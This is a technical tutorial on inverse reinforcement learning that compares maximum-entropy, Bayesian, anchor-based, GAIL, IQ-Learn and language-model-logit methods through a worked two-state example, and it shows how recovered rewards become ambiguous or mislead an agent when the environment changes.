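Abbeel and Ng proposed matching the expert's feature totals, which guarantees the same return as the expert's if the true reward is linear in the features. But Ziebart and colleagues point out that many policies, and many mixtures of policies, have the same totals, and that Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them.

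Their own rule is the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature totals, they choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some paths for reasons that the features do not supply. In a deterministic MDP, this distribution has the form

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z

where f(path) is the vector of feature totals along the path, w·f(path) is the path's return under weights w, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return makes a path e times as likely.

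Matching the totals turns out to be the same problem as finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

expert's average feature totals − expected feature totals under w

so the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the model does, and lowers the weight of any feature that the expert collects less of.

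When transitions are random, Ziebart and colleagues' first version multiplies exp(w·f(path)) by the probabilities of the transitions along the path, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can produce a risk-seeking agent. For example, suppose an agent can choose between a certain return of 3 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 1 per cent and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth only 0.1 on average, but its paths have a total weight of 0.01 × exp(10) + 0.99, or about 221, while the certain path has a weight of exp(3), or about 20. The agent therefore takes the gamble about 11 times as often as the certain return.

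Ziebart's 2010 version maximises causal entropy instead. This measures the unpredictability of the agent's actions given what it knows at the time, and excludes the unpredictability of the environment. The result is the soft-optimal policy of the first section, under which the agent chooses the certain return with odds of 18 to 1. Gleave and Toyer derive the method from a constrained optimisation problem in which the reward weights are Lagrange multipliers, so each weight is set to make an entropy-maximising agent collect the required amount of a feature. The algorithm alternates between computing the soft-optimal policy for the current weights and moving the weights along the gradient, using discounted feature totals.

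In the two-state example, the reward has one feature for being in A and one for being in B, and a soft-optimal expert starts in either state with equal probability. The expert's discounted time is 0.815 in A and 1.185 in B. A learner with both weights at zero presses each button half the time and spends a discounted time of 1 in each state, so the gradient is −0.185 for A and +0.185 for B. The learner adjusts the weights until they differ by 2. Because the two discounted times always sum to 2, B's weight gains exactly what A's loses, and the weights end at −1 and +1. If both weights had started at 5, they would have ended at 4 and 6.

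Ng and Russell's program gives the same numbers, but there the difference of 2 comes from a bound, while here it comes from the expert's mistakes. Only the added constant is arbitrary, and it depends on where the learner started. A small penalty on the squared weights would select −1 and +1 from any starting point. An L1 penalty would not select a single pair, because −2 and 0, −1 and +1, and 0 and 2 all have the same total absolute value.

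The policy, by contrast, is unique in every state the agent can reach. If two policies differed in such a state and both matched the expert's totals with the highest possible entropy, we could average how often they visit each state and take each action there. The policy with these average frequencies would also match the totals and would have higher entropy than either, so neither could have had the highest entropy.

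Even when the learned policy is unique, it may not be the expert's. No state-only reward can explain the expert from the earlier sections who presses the better button 71 per cent of the time in A and 90 per cent in B. Matching this expert's discounted time in B, which is 1.296, gives weights that differ by 3.62 and a policy that presses the better button 83 per cent of the time in both states. The learner spends as much discounted time in B as the expert does, but makes fewer mistakes than the expert in A and more in B. The guarantee that the learner's return equals the expert's also fails here, because it holds only if the features can express the true reward.

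Ziebart and colleagues tested their first version on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 states, and 22 features described the roads and turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning and 72.4 per cent for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. To make the weights easier to read, they converted them to seconds by setting the speed of interstate driving to 65 miles per hour. This conversion does not change which route has the highest reward.

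The same gradient works for a neural network if the derivatives of its output replace the features. Gleave and Toyer note that the argument from feature matching no longer applies, although the method seems to work well in practice. The main drawback is computation, because the algorithm has to solve the MDP again after every change to the weights. Rawat and Rust estimate that one round of value iteration takes about kn² operations for n states and k actions.

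### A posterior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) returns a probability for every reward instead of one answer. The researcher first chooses a prior, P(R), which says how plausible each reward is before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × π_R(a₀|s₀) × π_R(a₁|s₁) × …

where π_R is the Boltzmann-rational policy for the reward R. There are too many rewards to list, so the algorithm draws a sample of them with a Markov chain that visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that the method was hard to scale and that researchers had used it only in fairly simple environments.

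One way to get a single reward from a posterior over rewards is to take the mean. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average over the posterior equals the policy's expected return under the mean reward. A policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the highest average return over the posterior.

Ziebart and colleagues criticise the Boltzmann-rational model behind this method. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a first step. A Boltzmann-rational driver chooses between the two first steps with equal probability, so the separate route gets 50 per cent of the trips and the other two get 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the trips. On the taxi data, a Boltzmann-type model predicted 77.3 per cent of the distance correctly, 1.5 percentage points less than maximum entropy.

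Whichever noisy model the researcher uses, the data cannot change the relative probability of two rewards in the same equivalence class. Both rewards give every observation the same probability, so updating on the data multiplies their prior probabilities by the same factor. If one reward is twice as probable as the other in the prior, it is still twice as probable in the posterior after a million observations.

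In the two-state example, suppose the observer has unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1, and a uniform prior that allows each of the four rewards R(s,a) to be anything from −1 to 1. The data fix the two log-odds and nothing else. The posterior is then uniform over the part of the plane of equivalent rewards that lies within these limits. The reward for moving in A can still be anything from −1 to 1. The table compares the true rewards with the posterior mean, and with the mean under a narrower prior that allows only rewards from 0 to 1:

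| | Move in A | Stay in A | Stay in B | Move in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True average reward | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Posterior mean, prior from −1 to 1 | 0.15 | −0.56 | 0.56 | −0.15 |
| Posterior mean, prior from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The narrower prior gives an estimate close to the true rewards because they lie between 0 and 1, and few rewards in the class do. Both means explain the expert's behaviour perfectly, so we could not tell which prior is better from more of this expert's data.

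Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that a uniform prior over rewards can favour some policies over others. If we draw the four rewards of the example uniformly from −1 to 1, "always move" is optimal in 29 per cent of cases, each of the two policies that head for one state and stay there in 28 per cent, and "always stay" in 15 per cent. An observer with this prior therefore considers "always stay" about half as likely as any other policy before seeing the expert act.

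### Fixing part of the reward

Economists usually get a single reward function by fixing the reward of one reference action, or anchor, typically at zero. The anchor is usually doing nothing or choosing an outside option. Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine is the classic example.

The previous section derived two alternative rewards for the example, one with "stay" fixed at zero and one equal to log π, which needs no anchor and no knowledge of the dynamics. The table sets both beside the true reward, together with the soft Q-values that each reward produces:

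| State and action | True reward | Soft Q | "Stay" at zero | Soft Q | log π | Soft Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, move | 0.8 | 2.122 | 1.6 | 2.122 | −0.344 | −0.344 |
| A, stay | 0 | 1.233 | 0 | 1.233 | −1.233 | −1.233 |
| B, stay | 1 | 2.344 | 0 | 0.344 | −0.344 | −0.344 |
| B, move | 0.2 | 1.455 | −1.6 | −0.545 | −1.233 | −1.233 |

Under all three rewards, the better button's value is 0.889 higher than the other's in both states, so a soft-optimal expert with α = 1 presses it 71 per cent of the time. The rewards differ as explanations of this behaviour because only the true reward makes B the better state to be in.

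*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the anchor action. The researcher picks reference probabilities μ(a|s) and a number g(s) for each state, and requires

Σ μ(a|s) R(s,a) = g(s)

If μ puts all its weight on one action, this is an anchor. If μ gives every action the same weight and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. In the example, each better button then gets 0.444 and each worse one gets −0.444. Any choice of μ and g selects exactly one reward from the equivalence class.

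The method, called GenPQR, has two stages. The first trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π. The second treats log π(a|s) − g(s) as a reward and computes the Q-function of an agent that follows μ. It then subtracts that agent's average Q-value in each state from the Q-function and adds g(s) to get the normalised reward.

With "stay" as the anchor in the example, an agent that stays in A forever collects −1.233 per step, for a discounted total of −2.467. If it chooses "move" once and then stays wherever it ends up, the total is −0.867. The difference is 1.6, the reward for moving in A. Unlike the maximum-entropy algorithm, this method needs no repeated planning, because the reference policy μ never changes. An ordinary classifier and policy-evaluation method are enough.

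An earlier method, DeepPQR, also starts from an estimated policy, but it needs a fixed anchor action that appears often in the data. GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR in the experiments reported in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*. DeepPQR's estimates got worse when the anchor action was rare or there were many actions.

The numbers g(s) can also come from data. In medicine, a second data set may record how patients in each condition fared under standard care, even if it does not record which treatment each patient had. Setting μ to the expert's own policy and g to the average outcome in each state ties the reward to measured outcomes. In the example, the true average reward per step under the noisy expert is 0.567 in A and 0.767 in B, and an observer who knows these two numbers recovers all four true rewards. In an experiment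 with 20 actions, using this kind of second data set gave more accurate rewards than anchor-action methods that used only the behaviour.

Estimates from a finite sample also need error bars, which flexible IRL methods generally don't provide. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) provides confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the return of a new policy. The method uses log π in place of the reward, since log π gives correct differences between policies, and normalises the reward only when the quantity of interest requires it. Machine-learning estimates of the policy and the dynamics usually bias the final estimate, and a correction term removes most of this bias. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a minimum probability for every action, the confidence intervals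 are valid in large samples, and no regular estimator has a smaller large-sample variance.

Such an interval covers sampling error within the chosen normalisation. With "stay" set to zero in the example, the interval for moving in A would shrink towards 1.6 as more data were collected, although the true reward is 0.8.

### Averaging over the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli consider an agent that must act in a new environment with no information beyond the demonstrations. They classify existing methods by how each treats the rewards that fit the demonstrations. A "best-case" method uses any one of these rewards, in the hope that it is the right one. A "worst-case" method looks for the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest, which can make the agent too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss. The argument for the posterior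 mean applies again, so the agent should plan with the average reward, which they call the centroid.

The feasible set is unbounded, so it has no average unless bounds are imposed. Bounding each reward between −1 and 1 brings back the bias towards some policies. Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the state values and advantages that a reward produces, and prove that the sets of rewards for all deterministic policies then have the same volume. For noisy experts, the same holds for all policies that give each action at least some minimum probability.

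With these bounds, the centroid has a simple formula. In the earlier formula for a soft-optimal expert, α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')], the bounds on v are symmetric around zero, so v averages to zero in every state and only the first term remains. Up to scale and an added constant, which do not affect planning, the centroids are:

| Model of the expert | Centroid | In the two-state example |
|---|---|---|
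| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for the others | 1 and 0 |
| Soft-optimal | log π(a\|s) | −0.344 and −1.233 |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a\|s) minus its largest value in s | 0 and −0.889 |

The first row applies to states that the expert visits. In other states, the estimator gives every action a reward of 1/k, where k is the number of actions.

These formulas don't require knowledge of the dynamics, so the learner can estimate them from demonstrations. If the expert is optimal, the learner only has to see each state on the expert's paths once. If each of these n states appears in at least a fraction p of trajectories, about log(n/δ)/p trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with probability 1 − δ. A noisy expert requires more trajectories because the learner has to estimate how often each action occurs. The number of trajectories then also grows with 1/ε², where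 ε is the desired accuracy, and with 1/q, where q is the probability of the rarest action.

For an optimal expert, the centroid is the reward described earlier as a copy of the policy. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the expert moves right for a few steps on a 10 by 10 grid and then stops. The agent then plans in a new environment, where each directional action moves it in the opposite direction and, in some runs, certain cells are off limits. Planning with the centroid gave a policy close to the one whose visits and actions best match the expert's, and Lazzati and Metelli describe both policies as trying to "re-play" the demonstrated actions. Results were similar for stochastic experts.

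The simulations use small grids, deterministic transitions and full knowledge of the expert's policy in the states it visits. They compare the agent with a mimic of the expert, so they do not test whether the agent achieves what the expert wanted. An expert who walked right to reach a particular cell would now want the agent to press "left". The average over the feasible set instead favours pressing "right", because the goals that could explain the walk cancel out, leaving only the expert's choice of button.

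### Conventions and assumptions

If the expert's noise level is known and the environment stays the same, picking one member of the equivalence class is a convention, like measuring heights from sea level. This choice becomes an assumption about the expert when someone reads a single reward entry as a preference. For example, a researcher who concludes from a reward of −1.6 that the expert dislikes pressing "move" in B has assumed that staying is worth the same in both states.

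When the expert is optimal, fewer of the choices between feasible rewards are harmless. The feasible rewards differ in how much return each mistake loses, and every selection rule has to set these losses. The centroid and Ng and Russell's program both set them in ways that the expert's behaviour doesn't determine. The centroid gives every mistake the same loss, so it rates "always stay" and "always move" as equal whatever the true penalties are. Ng and Russell's program makes the losses from the closest mistakes as large as its bounds and its penalty allow.

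Restricting the reward to a few features, or to the state alone, is an assumption under any model of the expert, but behaviour can contradict it, as in the example of the expert whose error rates differ between A and B.

A Bayesian prior contains both kinds of choice. Enough data will override the prior between two rewards that predict different behaviour, provided the prior rules out neither, but no amount of data will override it within an equivalence class. To find out which results depend on the choice within the class, a researcher can add a potential-shaping term to the recovered reward, averaged over next states if the reward has the form R(s,a), and repeat the analysis. In the example, the ranking of policies would stay the same, but the reward for moving in A could take any value.

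## Methods that return a policy or a value function

The selection rules in the previous section all produce a reward. Other methods that grew out of IRL use rewards only as an intermediate step and return a policy or a Q-function. This suits users who only want a machine that drives or walks like the expert. An observer can still learn something about what the expert values from these outputs, but how much depends on the method.

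### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k features of the state. A policy's expected return is then w·µ, where w contains the weights and µ contains the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. They call µ the policy's feature expectations. From the demonstrations, the algorithm needs only an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, µ_E. It starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

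1. Find the weights, with a vector length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin.
2. Compute an optimal policy for these weights.
3. Compute the feature expectations of this policy and add it to the list.

The loop stops when the margin is at most ε, meaning that no allowed weights make the expert better than every policy on the list by more than ε. The true weights are among the allowed ones, so at least one policy on the list is at most ε worse than the expert under the true reward. The algorithm doesn't identify which policy this is, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer inspect the list and pick one.

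The alternative is to mix the policies, by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. The feature expectations of the mixture are the weighted average of those on the list, and some choice of probabilities brings them within ε of µ_E. For any weights w of length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|w·µ_mix − w·µ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖µ_mix − µ_E‖ ≤ ε

The guarantee holds for all allowed weights at once, so the algorithm never has to find the right ones.

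In the two-state example, the noisy expert who starts in A or B with equal probability spends a discounted time of 0.815 in A and 1.185 in B. If the features are being in A and being in B, and the first policy is "always stay", which spends a discounted time of 1 in each state, the first step gives weights of −0.71 for A and +0.71 for B. The optimal policy for these weights moves in A and stays in B, with discounted times of 0.556 in A and 1.444 in B. The expert's discounted times lie on the straight line between those of the two policies, so no reward makes the expert better than both, and the loop stops with a margin of zero.

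The mixture that matches the expert follows the optimal policy in 42 per cent of runs and "always stay" in the other 58 per cent. It has the same expected return as the expert under every state-only reward, but in more than half of the runs that start in A, the agent never leaves A, while the expert always leaves eventually. The last weights are also uninformative, because a margin of zero requires equal weights for A and B, which makes the reward constant.

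This happens because the best weights always point from the closest mixture of earlier policies towards the expert. A feature's weight shows how much more of it the expert collects than that mixture does. In Abbeel and Ng's simpler "projection" version, the weights equal the remaining gap, so they shrink to zero as the learner catches up. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier separating the expert from every strategy found so far.

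Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop needs at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) rounds. To estimate µ_E well enough with probability 1 − δ, it is sufficient to have

2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories, which comes to about 7,000 in the example for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the features cannot express the true reward exactly, the loss in return is at most proportional to the largest error at any state.

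They also tested the algorithm in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, such as avoiding collisions or hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, they picked a policy for each style by inspection, and every policy reproduced its style. They note that the reward weights generally make intuitive sense, though their theory guarantees nothing about them. For the careful driver, who preferred the right lane, that lane has the highest weight of any lane and collisions have a weight of −0.077.

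Other weights are harder to read as preferences. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The left lane has a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51, but the driver used neither lane, so the demonstration contains no evidence that the driver disliked the right lane more. The weights measure the gap between the demonstration and earlier policies, so they probably differ because those policies spent more time in the right lane.

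### From rewards to visit frequencies

Matching a few features can leave the learner's behaviour quite different from the expert's. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study the case where the reward can be any function R(s,a) and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the recovered reward. They work with costs, which are negated rewards.

Let ρ_π(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, and let ρ_E(s,a) be the same number for the expert. A policy's expected return is Σ ρ_π(s,a)R(s,a). Maximum causal entropy IRL, with an entropy weight of 1, looks for the reward that minimises

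max [H(π) + Σ ρ_π(s,a)R(s,a)] − Σ ρ_E(s,a)R(s,a)

where the maximum is over policies and H(π) is the expected discounted entropy. We can move the last sum inside the maximum, because it does not depend on π:

max [H(π) + Σ R(s,a)(ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a))]

This is also the Lagrangian for maximising the entropy H(π) subject to ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every state and action. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint. Ho and Ermon show that the entropy is strictly concave in the visit frequencies, so once IRL has found the multipliers, the reinforcement learning step has exactly one solution, a policy with the expert's visit frequencies.

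The visit frequencies also determine the policy, since π(a|s) is ρ_π(s,a) divided by the sum of ρ_π(s,a') over all actions a'. In the example, the noisy expert's frequencies in A are 0.577 for "move" and 0.237 for "stay", which sum to 0.814, so the probability of "move" is 0.577/0.814, or 71 per cent, as before.

The multipliers are less well determined because some of the constraints are redundant. Every arrival in a state must be followed by an action there, so the frequencies of any policy satisfy one balance equation for each state. The multipliers therefore have the same n free dimensions as the rewards R(s,a) that explain a noisy expert.

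If only the policy is needed, a learner can match the frequencies directly, without computing the multipliers. But exact matching works badly with a finite record, because if the expert happened never to press "move" in B during the recording, the learner could never press it there either. Ho and Ermon therefore add a convex penalty ψ on the reward to the IRL problem. They prove that the penalty replaces the exact constraints with a measure of distance between ρ_π and ρ_E, and that each choice of ψ gives a different measure. If ψ only restricts the reward to linear combinations of features, the result is a version of Abbeel and Ng's method with an entropy bonus.

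### Why the discriminator ends at one half

For generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon choose a penalty that turns the distance into a classification problem:

max Σ [ρ_π(s,a) log D(s,a) + ρ_E(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a))]

The maximum is over classifiers D, called discriminators, which estimate the probability that a state and action came from the learner rather than the expert. Up to a constant, the maximum equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies, which is zero only if the frequencies are the same. The algorithm alternates between improving the discriminator on new samples from the learner and updating the policy with −log D(s,a) as the reward, which is higher for steps that look more like the expert's.

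We can find the best discriminator separately for each state and action. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_π/D = ρ_E/(1 − D), and therefore

D(s,a) = ρ_π(s,a) / (ρ_π(s,a) + ρ_E(s,a))

When the learner matches the expert, the two frequencies are equal and D is one half for every state and action that they visit. The reward is then log 2, or about 0.69, for every step. Elsewhere, D can have any value. The table shows the reward at the start, when a learner in the example still presses each button half the time, and at the end:

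| State | Action | True average reward | −log D at the start | −log D at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | move | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| A | stay | 0 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| B | stay | 1 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| B | move | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The discriminator happens to put the four steps in the right order at the start, but by the end it gives a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. A new agent trained on the final discriminator would not learn to prefer either button. The information about the expert is now in the learner's policy.

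This result is exact only if the policy gets no entropy bonus. With a bonus of weight α, the learner's final policy is soft-optimal for the reward −log D, so the discriminator must still contain some information about a reward. When α is small, the differences in value are tiny. With α = 0.001, which Ho and Ermon tried on one task, a difference of only 0.0009 would make a learner press the better button 71 per cent of the time. Errors in training a neural network could easily hide such a difference. Ho and Ermon used no bonus on eight of their nine tasks.

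GAIL imitated the experts well in these tests, which were simulated control problems with demonstrations of about 50 steps each. On most of the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every data set tested, while directly copying the expert's actions never got above 60 per cent of the expert's performance. GAIL also needed practice in the simulator, roughly as much as it took to train the experts on the true reward.

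Researchers disagree about whether to call GAIL IRL. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) says that it does not fully qualify, because it does not recover the reward function. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) presents it as equivalent to solving an IRL problem and then running reinforcement learning. Both descriptions are accurate, because the equivalence concerns the policy that the two steps produce together. Adversarial IRL, a variant covered in the next section, is meant to produce a usable reward from similar training.

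### IQ-Learn and the inverse soft Bellman step

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the contest between a policy and a discriminator by learning a single soft Q-function. Its softmax gives the policy. The reward comes from solving the soft Bellman equation backwards:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]

Here V is the soft value function, with an entropy weight of 1. Garg and colleagues call this equation the inverse soft Bellman operator. With the soft Q-values of the two-state example, it gives the true averages:

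| State | Action | Q(s,a) | γE[V(s')] | R(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | move | 2.122 | 1.322 | 0.8 |
| A | stay | 1.233 | 1.233 | 0 |
| B | stay | 2.344 | 1.344 | 1 |
| B | move | 1.455 | 1.255 | 0.2 |

The harder part is finding Q. For every candidate Q-function, let R be the reward from the equation above. IQ-Learn maximises

E_E[φ(R(s,a))] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

The first term averages over the expert's steps, with later steps discounted, and favours high rewards for what the expert does. The second averages over starting states and stops the algorithm from simply raising all rewards, because that would raise the value of those states too. The function φ(x) = x − x²/(4c) penalises large rewards, and a larger c makes the penalty weaker. The objective is concave in Q and has a single maximum, so ordinary gradient methods can search for it.

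The expert's behaviour alone does not determine a single Q-function. If we add 10 to both Q-values in A, the softmax probabilities stay the same, and the recovered reward changes by potential shaping. The penalty selects one Q-function. With unlimited data and a very weak penalty, IQ-Learn would recover the equivalent reward with the smallest average square over the expert's steps. In the example, that reward is 0.05 for moving in A, −0.71 for staying in A, 0.34 for staying in B and −0.42 for moving in B.

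Across the four state-action pairs, these numbers have a correlation of 0.99 with the true averages. If the expert's true reward had been 2 for being in B, the expert would have behaved the same way. IQ-Learn would then have returned the same four numbers, but their correlation with the true averages would have been 0.36.

Garg and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between recovered and true rewards on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and take this as support for using IQ-Learn for IRL. The result is good evidence that the method works on Hopper with the reward its designers wrote. It can't be evidence that a similar correlation will hold for another expert, because, as the example shows, behaviour does not determine how close the reward selected by the penalty is to the true reward.

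The evidence that IQ-Learn imitates experts well does not depend on this choice. With one demonstration, it scored 3,546 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,533. On Humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL.

### Rewards for single transitions

The inverse soft Bellman step averages over next states, so it requires the dynamics. To avoid this, Garg and colleagues also give a formula for single transitions:

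R(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γV(s')

The formula needs only one observed next state, and the rewards it gives have the correct average for each state and action. Individual rewards can still be badly wrong. For "move" in A, the formula gives 2.122 − 1.344 = 0.78 if the move succeeds and 2.122 − 1.233 = 0.89 if it fails. The true rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the formula reverses their order.

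This reversal is systematic because Q(s,a), the value of the action before the next state is known, is the same for every next state, while the formula subtracts more when the next state has a higher value. For any given action, the next state with the highest value therefore always gets the lowest reward. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, which prevents "trivial use on reward transfer settings".

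### What a Q-function fixes and what a policy fixes

The exact soft Q-function, the dynamics and the discount factor together determine a unique reward R(s,a). For rewards of the form R(s,a,s'), they fix only the average over next states, so the reward is determined up to S'-redistribution. A soft-optimal policy in place of the Q-function determines the reward only up to both S'-redistribution and potential shaping.

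| Output, if estimated perfectly | Free dimensions of R(s,a) in the example | Free dimensions of R(s,a,s') |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-function | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Soft-optimal policy or its visit frequencies | 2 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Final GAIL discriminator, without an entropy bonus | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |

Skalse and colleagues prove a general rule behind this ordering. If one object can be computed from another, it has all of that object's ambiguity about the reward and may have more. We can compute the policy from the Q-function, so the policy can never be more informative about the reward.

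The rule also limits what IQ-Learn can recover. Its data come from the expert's policy, so any estimate based on them leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the policy does, unless something else is added. In the example, a Q-function contains two more numbers than a policy, one for each state, and IQ-Learn gets them from the penalty rather than the data.

### Rewards read from language-model logits

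A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this process as an MDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The reward is missing because most writing has no clear outcome like winning a game, so researchers have to infer it from data.

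Several recent papers conclude that a language model already contains a reward. The model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A soft-optimal policy has the same form, with soft Q-values in place of logits. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 paper proved that the logits are the optimal Q-function for a particular IRL objective and called the resulting reward "endogenous". The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations and that each token leads to exactly one next state.

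*LC-ERD* (2026) argues that training a model to predict the next token and fitting a Q-function to demonstrations are optimisation problems with the same set of solutions. It concludes that the model's logits are soft Q-values, and applies the inverse soft Bellman step to them to get a reward.

The second assumption removes one source of ambiguity. Because each transition has only one possible next state, S'-redistribution can affect only impossible transitions. The argument in *LC-ERD* still does not exclude potential shaping. The shared set of solutions contains many Q-functions, because adding a constant to all the logits after a given text leaves every probability unchanged.

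For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens with logits of 2 and 1, which gives probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent. Adding 10 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Without discounting, this addition raises the extracted reward of both tokens by 10 and lowers the reward of the token just before them by 10. Next-token training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine which pair of logits is right.

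The constants cancel over a complete answer. Without discounting, the extracted reward of a token is

log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. When we add up these rewards, all the V terms except the first and last cancel, as in potential shaping. If we set the value after the end of the answer to zero, the total is the log-probability of the answer plus a number that depends only on the prompt. The extracted reward therefore ranks complete answers to the same prompt exactly as the model's own probabilities do.

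The assumption that demonstrations are near-optimal is therefore crucial. If a misconception appears more often in the training text than its correction, a model that has learned the text well will assign the misconception a higher probability, and the reward extracted from the model will also be higher for the misconception.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example answers, is equivalent to a reduced version of IQ-Learn's objective without discounting. With the penalty removed, the objective for one example answer is the sum of Q(s,a) − V(s') over all tokens, minus V at the prompt. Regrouping the terms gives the sum of Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the log-probability of the answer, the quantity that supervised fine-tuning maximises.

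*Beyond Imitation* then uses potential shaping to eliminate the value terms and scores each token by its log-probability relative to a baseline. A reinforcement learning algorithm can use these scores as rewards for further training. Adding a constant to the logits does not change the scores, so they avoid the problem with *LC-ERD*'s argument. Using them selects one member of the equivalence class, as using log π as the reward did for the two-state expert. This choice affects which token gets the credit for a good answer, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about that.

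Another objection is that such rewards may generalise poorly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses rewards computed from a model's token probabilities after training on pairs of better and worse answers. In its equations, how training on one answer changes the reward of another depends on a coefficient for each pair of tokens. The coefficient compares the actual tokens with the model's predictions. Raising the reward of one answer therefore need not raise the reward of a paraphrase that uses different words. Q-RM, an alternative described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, trains a separate model on preference data to output token-level Q-values instead of using the text generator's own probabilities.

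### When a policy is enough

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews models of how people choose routes and plan their days, and argues that the choice between a policy and a reward should depend on the question. A policy is enough to predict a driver's next turn on a familiar network. To interpret the driver's choices, for example to estimate how much they would pay to save an hour of travel, a researcher needs preferences that the data and assumptions identify, or a reward that has proved stable across settings. If drivers slow each other down, predicting the effect of a new road also requires a model of congestion, because even a perfectly recovered reward for each driver does not include the other drivers' reactions.

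Tolls are an intermediate case. A policy does not directly show how drivers would respond to a toll they have never paid. But if the expert is soft-optimal with a known noise level and the dynamics stay the same, any reward in the equivalence class gives the right prediction, because adding the same toll to two equivalent rewards leaves them equivalent. In the two-state example, suppose each press of "move" now incurs a toll of 0.5. Under both the true reward and log π, the predicted probability that the expert presses "move" falls from 71 to 62 per cent in A and from 29 to 18 per cent in B. An observer who has only the policy can compute log π and use it as the reward.

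This stops working when the dynamics change. Tran and colleagues warn that a policy that predicts each turn accurately may fail to reach the destination after a road closes. Using log π as the reward does not help. Under this reward, the soft value of every state is zero whatever the dynamics are, so the soft-optimal policy is always the old one. If someone swapped the two buttons, an agent with this reward would fail just as a copy of the expert's policy would.

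## Using the recovered reward when the environment changes

A reward that explains the expert perfectly can also fail after a much smaller change than swapping the buttons. In the two-state example, suppose an observer recovers a reward of −4 for a successful "move" from A and 20 for a failed one, with all other rewards correct. The average for "move" in A is 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 20 = 0.8, as it is under the true reward. Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal experts would therefore all behave the same under either reward.

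Suppose that the success rate of "move" rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The recovered reward for "move" in A then averages 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 20 = −1.6. Reaching B adds at most 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9 in later rewards, which is too little to offset this, so an agent that optimises the recovered reward stays in A and never earns any true reward. An agent with the true reward would press "move", with an expected return of 1.89. If the success rate instead falls to 0.7, the recovered reward for "move" in A averages 3.2. The agent that optimises it then moves in A, but it also leaves B so that it can press "move" in A again.

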